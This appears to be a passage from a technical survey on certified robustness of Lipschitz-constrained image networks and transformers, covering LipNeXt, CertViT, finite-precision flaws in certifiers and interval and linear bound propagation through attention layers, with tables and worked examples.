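The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 0.5 it can do everything MinMax does. For example, the pair (1, 3) can be sorted by rotating it to its scaled difference and sum, (−1.41, 2.83), taking the absolute value of the first number, and rotating back to get (3, 1). LipNeXt uses β = 0.75, but the choice matters little on CIFAR-10, where it certifies 73.2% with β = 0.75, 72.7% with MinMax and 72.5% with β = 1.

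After the last block, the network reduces each channel to one number by taking its l2 norm over all positions. This pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the pooled vector has the same l2 norm as the whole feature map. Averaging can shrink the norm, since a channel with the values 3, −3, 3 and −3 at four positions has an l2 norm of 6 but averages to 0.

Hu and colleagues also tested how much the shift contributes. The 256-million-parameter network certifies 53.6% on CIFAR-10 with no shift and 67.4% with all channels shifted. They suggest that shifting every channel destroys information about where a feature was. Without a shift, no patch can influence another before the final pooling, yet the network is only 3 points below the much smaller transformer with one-Lipschitz attention from the controlled comparison.

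### The effects of design and size

The main baseline in these experiments is BRONet, a convolutional network by Lai and colleagues (2025). Its convolutions are orthogonal because they apply a generalized mirror reflection at each spatial frequency. The table gives the certified accuracy that Hu and colleagues report at 36/255 without generated images.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
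|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later LiResNet | 83M | 69.8 | 40.2 | 26.2 |
| BRONet | 68M (75M on Tiny-ImageNet) | 70.6 | 40.2 | 29.0 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 71.2 | 41.3 | 32.0 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 73.2 | 44.1 | 35.0 |

At a similar size, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 and 1.1 points on the two CIFAR datasets and by 3.0 points on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR differences are small enough that another training run might change them. Making LipNeXt four times larger adds 2.0 and 2.8 points on the CIFAR datasets and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Most of its lead on CIFAR therefore comes from size, while design and size contribute equally on Tiny-ImageNet. At radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10, however, the larger network certifies 43.3%, compared with 45.9% for the smaller one.

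With generated images, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reaches 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and 55.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.3% and 49.1% for BRONet. Without a score for a small LipNeXt trained this way, these results do not separate the two effects.

ImageNet results follow. Each radius has its own trained model, and the times are for one machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 1 (%) |
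|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 5.3 | 35.0 | 14.2 |
| Later LiResNet | 83M | Yes | – | 38.3 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 10.5 | 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | – | 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 8.9 | 40.3 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 17.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 |

The largest LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet trained with generated images, although it has over 20 times as many parameters. However, the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes less time per epoch than BRONet, and its certified accuracy is 2.7 points higher when neither uses generated images. LipNeXt uses only matrix multiplications and shifts, which run in a fast 16-bit number format. LiResNet occasionally overflowed in that format, and BRONet needs complex numbers at higher precision.

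Hu and colleagues measured how LipNeXt scales on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1. Nearly all of its parameters are in the two square matrices of each block, so the parameter count is about twice the depth times the width squared. Each cell gives ordinary and certified accuracy in percent.

| Parameters | Growing the width, 32 blocks | Growing the depth, width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 64M | Width 1,024: 40.5 / 22.9 | 8 blocks: 30.7 / 22.4 |
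| 128M | Width 1,456: 43.5 / 24.5 | 16 blocks: 43.5 / 24.7 |
| 256M | Width 2,048: 45.8 / 26.2 | 32 blocks: 45.8 / 26.2 |
| 512M | Width 2,896: 48.5 / 28.2 | 64 blocks: 47.0 / 26.9 |
| 1B | Width 4,096: 51.7 / 30.0 | 128 blocks: 47.5 / 26.8 |

Each doubling of model size through added width raises certified accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth stops helping after 64 blocks. A second experiment held the size at one billion parameters and varied the model's shape.

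| Blocks | Width | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5 | 28.6 |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1 | 28.9 |

The last row describes the same network as the last depth entry in the previous table, but its certified accuracy is 28.9% here and 26.8% there. Hu and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so differences of about 2 points between single entries deserve little weight. If the higher figure is right, certified accuracy keeps improving with depth up to 128 blocks.

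The scaling results also give a rough estimate of a small LipNeXt's certified accuracy on the full ImageNet. Shrinking the model from one billion parameters to 64 million lowers certified accuracy by 7.1 points, or about a quarter. Applying either reduction to the 21.1% at radius 1 gives 14% to 16%, compared with 14.2% for the 51-million-parameter LiResNet. Most of the gain at that radius therefore seems to come from size, and the design's main contribution is to make that size feasible.

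### Whether these networks are transformers

Menon and colleagues describe LipShiFT as transformer-based, and it keeps the staged layout and patch tokens of the model it modifies. The argument for calling it a transformer rests on work such as MetaFormer, which found that a transformer's general layout still works when a very simple mixing step replaces attention. On this view, shifting is another way to mix tokens.

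LipNeXt is harder to describe this way. It has no attention, layer normalization, residual connections or separate feed-forward block, and it takes its overall design from LiResNet. Mathematically, it is also a convolutional network, although Hu and colleagues call it convolution-free. After a block's shift and matrix multiplications, each new token is a weighted sum of the old token and its four neighbours, with the same weight matrices at every position, which is a 3 × 3 convolution with zeros in the corners. Brau and colleagues also describe the shift as emulating a convolution. They discuss LipNeXt and also state that no transformer has certificates at convolutional radii.

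LipNeXt's scores are evidence that orthogonal convolutions that need little computation scale well, but they do not show that certification works for networks whose mixing depends on the image. A shift network also cannot reuse the attention weights of a pretrained transformer, because it has no query, key or value projections.

### Certificates in finite precision

All of these certificates are proved for exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Errors can enter through the computed Lipschitz constant, the stored weights, or the network's arithmetic during inference.

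LipShiFT and LiResNet estimate spectral norms with the power method, which underestimates them. Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, overestimates them. Consider a matrix that doubles one direction and preserves the other, so its true norm is 2. If the power method starts halfway between the two directions, the estimates compare as follows.

| Iterations | Power method | Gram iteration |
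|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Stopping the power method after one iteration in each of twelve such layers would make the certified radius 31% too large. If the method started exactly along the second direction, it would return 1 no matter how many iterations it ran.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the GloRo code. First, a bug in the rescaling step made the power method return far too small a Lipschitz constant for layers with small weights. To exploit it, they took an ordinary handwritten-digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This does not meaningfully change the network's true constant, but the code then certified nearly every test image at a radius of 1.58.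 Attacks within that radius changed the prediction for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Second, the code certified any input with equal scores for all classes, at any radius, although the slightest change to such an input can alter the class. Third, rounding turned the constants of networks with tiny weights into 0.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier that runs Gram iteration in exact fractions, and proved its code correct with a program verifier. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 0.22 points lower than that of the GloRo code, but the exact arithmetic was slow, taking hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons.

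LipNeXt avoids estimating norms, but it requires the stored matrices to be orthogonal. Hu and colleagues train it in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits and a relative rounding error of up to 0.4%. In bfloat16, the 0.9998 of the FastExp example rounds to 1, and the step stretches vectors by a factor of 1.0002 instead of 1.00000002. Implementations often keep a more precise copy of the weights for this reason, but Hu and colleagues do not state the precision they used for updates or certification. Each block multiplies by $R$, $R^\top$ and $M$, so a 32-block network has 96 of these multiplications. If rounding left each matrix with a norm of 1.004, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as 1.47, instead of the 1 used for certification.

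This is easy to check after training, because for any matrix

$$\lVert X\rVert^2 \le 1 + \lVert X^\top X - I\rVert_F,$$

where the last term is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If no entry of $X^\top X - I$ exceeds $10^{-7}$ in a matrix of width 2,048, the norm is at most about 1.0001, and 96 such multiplications reduce the certified radius by under 1%.

Even with a correct Lipschitz constant, the network's own calculations contain rounding errors. The slack in the certificate may not cover these errors, because networks trained for certification leave little slack. For a GloRo network on handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues found by search that the true constant is at least 83% of the computed bound.

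Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether the slack is enough and found counterexamples to the verified certifier. The radii of these counterexamples depend on the number format.

| Format | Radii of the counterexamples |
|---|---|
| float64 | $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| float32 | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
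| float16 | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |

In float32 these radii are far too small to matter, and a search at the standard radii found no false certificate for any test image of the ordinarily trained models. Bfloat16 rounds eight times more coarsely than float16. If the radii grow in proportion to the rounding error, counterexamples would appear at radii between about 0.003 and 0.07, up to half the standard 36/255. This extrapolates from small dense networks, but it is a good reason to run a LipNeXt in float32 when certifying.

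Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large even in float32. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. These changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but the large numbers cause rounding errors in float32. The altered network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. An attack refuted 24 of those certificates. With the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

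A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant and adds to the required margin a bound on how far rounding can move the scores of any input within the certified radius. His certifier takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the attacks refuted, but it handles only dense networks with ReLU. Extending it to LipNeXt looks feasible, since shifts and absolute values involve no rounding, though the matrix multiplications, the added constants and the square root in the pooling step would each need an error bound.

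## Converting pretrained transformers

LipShiFT and LipNeXt have to be trained from scratch. In *CertViT*, an ICML 2023 workshop paper, Kavya Gupta and Sagar Verma instead start from pretrained vision transformers and try to lower their Lipschitz constants without losing much accuracy. They replace dot-product attention with L2 attention, shrink the weight matrices one layer at a time, and then fine-tune the network.

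### Small weights with similar outputs

The shrinking stage first runs training images through the network and records the input $x_t$ and output $y_t$ of every layer. For each layer it then looks for a new weight matrix $W$ that solves

$$\min_W \sum_{i,j}|W_{ij}| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t(W)^2 \le \eta \;\text{ for every batch of } T \text{ examples.}$$

Here $d_t(W)$ is the distance from $Wx_t$ to the nearest value that the layer's activation maps to $y_t$. With ReLU, a recorded output of 2 requires a value of 2, while a recorded output of 0 accepts any value at or below 0. The original matrix meets the constraint exactly, so a solution always exists. The theory assumes an activation that never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. GELU, which transformers use, meets neither condition.

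The sum of absolute values is only a stand-in for the Lipschitz constant. The diagonal matrices with entries (1, 1) and (2, 0) both have a sum of 2, but their spectral norms are 1 and 2. The spectral norm never exceeds the sum, but this bound is loose for large matrices. A random orthogonal matrix of width 768 has a spectral norm of 1 and a sum of about 17,000.

Gupta and Verma solve the problem with the Douglas–Rachford method, a standard algorithm that alternates between two goals. Let $\widehat{W}$ be the current matrix.

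1. Soft-thresholding moves every entry of $\widehat{W}$ towards zero by $\beta$ and sets entries smaller than $\beta$ to zero, which gives $W$. This is in effect magnitude pruning, a way of compressing networks by deleting their smallest weights.
2. Projection takes the mirrored matrix $2W - \widehat{W}$ and finds the nearest matrix $\widetilde{W}$ that satisfies the output constraint. No formula gives this matrix directly, so the algorithm approaches it in small steps, one batch at a time.
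3. The update adds $\lambda(\widetilde{W} - W)$ to $\widehat{W}$, with $\lambda$ between 1.1 and 1.3 in the experiments.

Two of the printed formulas seem to contain mistakes. The thresholding formula does not stop at zero, so with $\beta = 0.1$ an entry of 0.05 would become −0.05. The update has $W$ and $\widetilde{W}$ in reverse order, which would enlarge the weights whenever the outputs are strictly within tolerance.

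Here is one thresholding step with $\beta = 0.1$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.4 \\ -0.05 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm falls from 1.01 to 0.88. The outputs change too. For the input (1, 1) the first matrix gives (1.3, 0.55) and the second gives (1.1, 0.5), a squared error of 0.0425. If the tolerance $\eta$ is 0.01, the weights have to move back. The matrix closest to the thresholded one that meets the tolerance is roughly

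$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.35 \\ 0.01 & 0.51 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a norm of 0.95, so restoring the outputs undoes over half of the reduction.

The choice of $\beta$ matters a lot at realistic model sizes. The main text of *CertViT* gives $\beta = 0.01$ and $\eta = 0.1$ for all experiments, but the appendix lists $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.25 and $\eta = 0.01$. The entries of an orthogonal matrix of width 768 are typically about 0.036 in magnitude, so a threshold of 0.01 would delete about a fifth of them and a threshold of 0.1 would delete more than 99%.

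The algorithm processes all layers in parallel to save time, but it trains each layer to reproduce its outputs for the inputs it received in the original network. Changing the earlier layers changes the inputs to the later ones, and fine-tuning on the training set has to correct the resulting errors. Gupta and Verma compare this fine-tuning to retraining after pruning. They describe no constraint that keeps the norms low during fine-tuning and no objective that rewards large margins.

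### From dot products to distances

Converting the attention layers looks easy at first, because distances and dot products are closely related:

$$-\|q - k\|^2 = 2\,q\cdot k - \|k\|^2 - \|q\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every key compared with a given query, so it cancels in the softmax. Distance-based scores are therefore equivalent to twice the dot product minus a penalty that grows with the key's length. Kim and colleagues use the identity to compute L2 attention with almost no extra computation, and *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) uses a similar rewriting to run a simplified form of L2 attention on standard attention code.

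Replacing dot products with negative squared distances penalizes keys with large norms, which can reverse what a head attends to. For a query (1, 0) and keys (1, 0) and (3, 0), the dot products are 1 and 3, so the second key gets 88% of the weight. The squared distances are 0 and 4, so under distance-based attention the first key gets 98%.

In trained models, the two measures of similarity often agree better than this. *AttentionViz* (2023) finds rank correlations of −0.87 and −0.88 between dot products and cosine distances in two pretrained vision transformers. Euclidean distance, which L2 attention uses, generally correlated more weakly with dot products.

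Those comparisons keep the query and key matrices separate, but the Lipschitz bound on L2 attention requires one shared matrix. Sharing makes the scores symmetric before the softmax, so the score between two patches is the same in both directions. Each token's highest score is also always with itself, because its distance from itself is 0. For example, a shared matrix cannot reproduce a pretrained head whose query matrix swaps two features so that the token (1, 0) attends most to the token (0, 1).

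The converted layers therefore need retraining. Gupta and Verma replace the transformer's attention layers, freeze the rest of the encoder, and train the new layers for 40 to 70 epochs on ImageNet. Most of the converted models have about 8% fewer parameters, since each new layer has one fewer matrix. Accuracy falls by 0.1 to 1.7 points across their 14 models.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy when they used L2 attention as a baseline for SpecFormer. Starting from pretrained weights, a standard-sized transformer reached 77.4% on ImageNet with L2 attention and 79.1% with dot products. The effect varied more on smaller datasets. On CIFAR-100, a small vision transformer dropped from 63.5% to 53.2%, while a small Swin Transformer gained 0.3 points. Their CIFAR-10 scores for L2 attention, LipsFormer, SpecFormer and the ordinary small transformer match to the decimal those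 that Bouri and colleagues list at an attack radius of 8/255. But the scores in the SpecFormer paper come from pretrained models under attacks of only 2/255, so the comparison with ART may mix two attack strengths.

### Certified accuracy on convolutional networks

Gupta and Verma first tested the shrinking stage on networks of convolutional and dense layers, without attention. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. The radius is 1.58 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 36/255 on the other datasets. The Local-Lip training method tightens the Lipschitz bound near each image by ignoring the parts of the network whose activations are constant there.

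| Dataset and layers | GloRo | Local-Lip | CertViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 convolutional and 3 dense | 50.1 | 55.8 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional and 3 dense | 49.0 | 67.6 | 69.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 convolutional and 2 dense | 49.3 | 54.1 | 57.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 convolutional and 2 dense | 21.3 | 22.9 | 25.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8 convolutional and 2 dense | 22.4 | 27.4 | 26.3 |

CertViT claims better certified accuracy than existing work on every dataset, but Local-Lip is ahead on Tiny-ImageNet. The baselines also look weak. For the six-convolution network on CIFAR-10, Menon and colleagues list 60.0% for GloRo and 60.7% for Local-Lip, both above the 57.3% in CertViT. The 69.1% is surprisingly high, because it would put a network with 2.5 million parameters about level with the later LiResNet, which certifies 69.8% with 83 million parameters when trained without generated images. That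 result needs an independent check.

The comparison of operation counts leaves out the training of the original network, as Gupta and Verma acknowledge. With that training included, the six-convolution network takes $36.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations. This is still far below GloRo's $140.1 \times 10^{13}$, but slightly more than the $35.0 \times 10^{13}$ of BCP, an older method that combines a Lipschitz bound with interval bounds.

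### Certified accuracy on small transformers

Gupta and Verma trained the small transformers with L2 attention from the start on each dataset, so there were no dot-product weights to convert, and then applied the shrinking stage. They also tried existing Lipschitz training methods on these transformers, with some modifications, and certified no images. The table shows the results, with accuracies in percent. The last column is $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, the margin an image needs to be certified at the reported bound.

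| Dataset | Bound before | Bound after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After, under PGD attack | Certified | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ | 1.2 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 64.2 | 54.5 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 9.1 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 42.7 | 33.1 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | $6.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 12.1 | 55.3 | 46.2 | 21.6 | 9.1 | 2.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ | 13.2 | 42.4 | 36.3 | 13.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

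Menon and colleagues use the last three certified scores as the transformer baseline for LipShiFT, which scores 25 to 30 points higher. They list the baseline networks as having 41, 49 and 91 million parameters, ten times the figures in CertViT. As a result, they describe LipShiFT as nearly half the size of the baseline network on Tiny-ImageNet, when it is about five times as large.

A prediction is correct if the true class has a positive margin, but certifying it requires a margin above the value in the last column. In a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the margin is the logarithm of the odds between the top two classes. A margin of 2.6 means odds of 14 to 1, which a network that gets only 36% of Tiny-ImageNet right will rarely reach. The Lipschitz bounds for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are nearly equal, yet the share of correct predictions that are certified falls from 20% on CIFAR-100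 to 6% on Tiny-ImageNet, probably because margins are smaller on the harder dataset.

Most of the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy comes from the network's fragility rather than from a loose bound. No valid certificate can cover an image that an attack causes the network to misclassify, so certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowers accuracy by 32.4 points, and a tighter bound could recover at most the remaining 9.6 points of the gap. The split is similar on the other three datasets.

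This fragility comes partly from the method's goal, because the constraint requires each layer to reproduce its old outputs on the training data. If the original network gave two similar images very different scores, any network that reproduces those scores changes just as sharply between them.

### Attacks on large ImageNet models

The test of conversion itself uses 14 ImageNet models with 5.7 to 304 million parameters, and only the two smallest obtained any certificate. The table shows selected results, with accuracies in percent and a radius of 36/255. PGD accuracy is measured on 1,000 images, one per class.

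| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, final | PGD, original | PGD, final | Final bound | Margin needed | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 63.0 | 57.9 | 29.1 | 32.4 | 10.9 | 2.2 | 21.7 |
| DeiT-T | 72.6 | 67.2 | 30.4 | 31.6 | 13.6 | 2.7 | 17.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 48.2 | 51.3 | 72.9 | 14.6 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.8 | 73.2 | 57.0 | 59.3 | 1,720 | 343 | 0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 82.6 | 77.8 | 71.8 | 74.8 | $1.7 \times 10^9$ | $3.4 \times 10^8$ | 0 |
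| Swin-L | 81.5 | 73.9 | 28.1 | 30.2 | $4.1 \times 10^{10}$ | $8.2 \times 10^9$ | 0 |

A margin of 14.6 corresponds to odds of two million to one, so it is unsurprising that ViT-S/16 certifies no images. Its bound is only 6.7 times that of ViT-T/16, which has the same depth and half the width. That is a difference of 8% per branch if spread evenly over the 24 residual branches of a twelve-layer transformer. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.36 per branch for ViT-B/16 and 1.56 for ViT-L/16, which has 48 branches. The factor would have to be about 1.14 with 24 branches, or 1.07 with 48, to certify an image with a margin of 5.

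Loose certificates are the main obstacle for the large models. ViT-B/16 still classifies 59.3% of the tested images correctly under attack, but its certificate covers none of them.

Gupta and Verma count the higher PGD scores as a success. The scores are 0.9 to 3.9 points above those of the original models, but ordinary accuracy is 4.5 to 7.6 points lower. With 1,000 test images, each score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so some of the smaller gains may be chance. Even the larger gains only show that this attack succeeded less often.

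The conversion also requires a lot of computation. For ViT-B/16, training the new attention layers took 50 epochs, and the shrinking stage used 20% more computation than that.

### Whether the small bounds are valid

The two non-zero ImageNet scores depend on whole-network Lipschitz bounds of 10.9 and 13.6, which are hard to reconcile with the architecture. If all 24 branches of ViT-T/16 contribute equally and the rest of the network has a constant of 1, each branch must have a constant of about 0.1 to give a total of 10.9, compared with 12.7 before shrinking. An L2 attention layer with 196 tokens and three heads has a bound of 41 when all its spectral norms are 1, so the product of its query, value and output norms would have to be about 0.0026 to reach 0.1. Attention would then add almost nothing to the tokens, yet ordinary accuracy fell by only 4.6 points.

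Another possibility is that the calculation leaves out part of the network. Gupta and Verma give a product formula for a plain stack of layers and do not explain how the residual connections enter it. If the branches had an average constant of 1.1 and the product ignored the connections around them, the correct bound would be $2.1^{24}$, or more than 50 million. They also do not discuss layer normalization, which the pretrained models contain and whose constant can reach 1,000 under common settings. Two smaller errors also push the bound down. The power method underestimates spectral norms, and they use 1.12 for GELU instead of the true value, which is slightly below 1.13. The GELU error alone could make the bound up to 10% too small over twelve layers.

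The attack results are consistent with the certificates, since certified accuracy stays below PGD accuracy for both models. But they suggest that the function changed little, because accuracy under attack for ViT-T/16 rose by only 3.3 points while the reported bound fell by a factor of about $10^{26}$. The certified accuracies of 21.7% and 17.3% are best treated as unconfirmed until someone recomputes the bounds with every component included.

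### Later work on pretrained weights

In their July 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still call constraining a transformer's Lipschitz constant an open research problem. The later methods that start from pretrained vision transformers keep dot-product attention, so they have no global Lipschitz bound. Their evaluations cover only resistance to attacks.

SpecFormer fine-tunes pretrained models with its penalty on singular values. On ImageNet, this raises ordinary accuracy from 79.1% to 80.0%, and accuracy under a two-step PGD attack with an l-infinity radius of 2/255 from 10.8% to 11.6%. When Hu, Zheng and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training, accuracy under a 100-step attack rose by only 0.2 points.

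JaSMin, the attention penalty of Yudin and colleagues, acts on the attention weights instead of the weight matrices. For each head, it penalizes the logarithm of the largest value across tokens of $p_1(1-p_1+p_2)$, their bound on the softmax Jacobian. If training holds this value below 0.1, each token's largest attention weight must be either under 0.12 or over 0.88, so attention is either spread out or concentrated on one token. A second version penalizes the ratio of this value to a similar one computed from the $k$-th largest weight, which favours spreading attention evenly over at least $k$ tokens.

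Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-100 with each penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, and both attacks use an l-infinity radius of 2/255.

| Fine-tuning | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1 | 27.5 | 2.1 |
| SpecFormer penalty on all three matrices | 90.1 | 28.1 | 3.1 |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.8 | 32.6 | 3.6 |
| JaSMin, ratio version with $k = 10$ | 91.1 | 30.3 | 2.5 |

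They also measured the Jacobian norm of each model at every test image, leaving out the patch embedding. JaSMin lowered the norm considerably, while SpecFormer's penalty hardly changed its average. These norms are power-method estimates of the slope at single points, so they cannot support a certificate. Even a perfect verifier could certify at most 3.6% of the images at this radius for the first version of JaSMin, because that is the model's accuracy under AutoAttack.

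*Robust Vision Transformers via Lipschitz Certification and Attention Regularization*, a student project by Setia and Jayanandan, combines JaSMin with CertViT's constraints on small networks. On handwritten digits, they report a 21% improvement in accuracy under PGD attack, and they note that robustness can improve even when the global Lipschitz bound loosens.

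## Training and verifying small transformers with propagated bounds

Bound propagation can certify a transformer that keeps ordinary dot-product attention. It bounds every value in the network for inputs near one image, so it does not need a Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs. However, each multiplication of two uncertain values loosens the bounds, and this looseness grows quickly with depth. The published results therefore come mainly from networks with one to three layers, many of which classify text.

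### Intervals through an attention layer

IBP passes through one attention head in three steps.

1. It bounds the scores. The product of a query entry and a key entry lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products of their end points. A score adds up one such product for each dimension of the head and divides by the square root of that dimension. With 16 dimensions and all entries between −0.224 and 0.224, each product lies within ±0.05 and each score within ±0.2.
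2. It bounds the softmax weights. A token's weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits, and largest in the opposite case.
3. It multiplies each weight's interval by the interval of the corresponding value and adds up the results.

Take 64 tokens whose scores can be anything between −0.2 and 0.2. Each weight then lies between

$$\frac{e^{-0.2}}{e^{-0.2}+63e^{0.2}} = 0.0105 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2}+63e^{-0.2}} = 0.0231.$$

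If all 64 values equal 1, the output is exactly 1, because the weights add up to 1. IBP adds up 64 separate intervals and bounds the output between 0.67 and 1.48. The interval for each weight is exact, but adding the intervals separately doesn't account for the fact that the 64 weights cannot all reach their upper limits at once.

Subtracting a constant $c$ from each value before taking the weighted average, then adding $c$ back, leaves the output unchanged. In this case, setting $c = 1$ removes all the uncertainty and therefore the error. The error remains when the values differ. If half of the tokens have the value 1 and half have −1, IBP gives a range of ±0.40, while the true range is ±0.20.

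The excess compounds in deeper networks. Suppose a second layer takes the first layer's outputs as its tokens, with one number per token and every weight matrix equal to 1. All the tokens are exactly 1, so the true output is again 1. IBP starts from the range 0.67 to 1.48, which gives scores between 0.45 and 2.19 and an output between 0.12 and 7.84. After a third such layer, the range runs from almost 0 to 502.

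### Linear bounds for products and softmax

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended linear relaxation to attention and described their algorithm as the first to verify transformers. They derived linear bounds for a product of two uncertain quantities. For $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, they use

$$l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y \;\le\; xy \;\le\; u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y.$$

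The lower bound follows from $(x-l_x)(y-l_y) \ge 0$ and the upper bound from $(x-l_x)(u_y-y) \ge 0$. The bounds differ by at most the product of the widths of the two ranges.

For example, suppose $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and always add to 2 because both depend on the same pixel. The true product lies between 0.99 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0.81 to 1.21. The linear bounds are $0.9x + 0.9y - 0.81$ and $1.1x + 0.9y - 0.99$, and substituting $y = 2 - x$ gives a range of 0.99 to 1.03.

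Softmax takes the exponential of each score, adds up the exponentials, takes the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies each exponential by that reciprocal. The exponential and the reciprocal are convex curves, so the straight line between the end points bounds each from above and a tangent bounds it from below. For scores between −0.2 and 0.2, the two lines for the exponential are about 0.02 apart, while its interval is 0.40 wide. The sum is already linear, and the product uses the formula above.

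In the example with 64 tokens, taking both tangents at 1, the midpoint value for the exponential and its average, bounds the output between about 0.95 and 1.18, a range less than a third as wide as IBP's. The bounds still aren't exactly 1 because the method relaxes each of the 64 products separately and the small errors add up.

Linear bounds can be carried through a network backward or forward. A backward pass starts at the output and replaces each layer's values with bounds in terms of the layer before, until only the input remains. This usually gives tighter bounds, but it is slow in attention layers because every output depends on every position. A forward pass bounds each value directly in terms of the perturbed input. Shi and colleagues use the forward pass inside attention layers and the backward pass elsewhere. For small one-layer models on Yelp reviews, this took 26 seconds and certified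 an average l2 radius of 0.946, compared with 140 seconds and 0.947 for a fully backward method. The fully forward method took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

The saving depends on how many tokens the attacker can change. The experiments perturbed one or two words in a sentence, so the forward pass had few inputs to track. An image perturbation can change every patch, and the forward pass then has to track all of them.

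Shi and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization, as LipsFormer's CenterNorm later did. They reported tighter bounds and similar accuracy.

The table compares certified radii for transformers trained without any robustness objective. Each radius is the l2 distance that one word's embedding can move without changing the prediction, averaged over ten test sentences. The "nearest failure" columns give the distance to the closest real word that changes the prediction when it replaces the original.

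| Layers | Yelp, IBP | Yelp, linear | Yelp, nearest failure | SST, IBP | SST, linear | SST, nearest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer divides the radius certified by IBP by several hundred or more, while the distance to the nearest failure found hardly changes. Linear bounds lose much less per layer, but on Yelp the radius they certify falls from 48% of that distance with one layer to 7% with three. The bounds may be tighter than this gap suggests, because the search for failures tried only real words, and a closer point in the embedding space might also change the prediction. Shi and colleagues left out large pretrained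 models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

### Training on the bounds

Training can make a network easier to verify. Let $m_i$ be the proven lower limit on the correct class's lead over class $i$, across all permitted inputs. The certified loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big),$$

which is at least as large as the ordinary cross-entropy loss at the worst permitted input. Suppose the correct class leads its two rivals by 2 and 1 on the clean image, but the proven limits are 1 and −0.5. The clean loss is 0.41 and the certified loss is 1.10. Gradient descent on the certified loss can lower it by making the network more robust or by making the bounds tighter.

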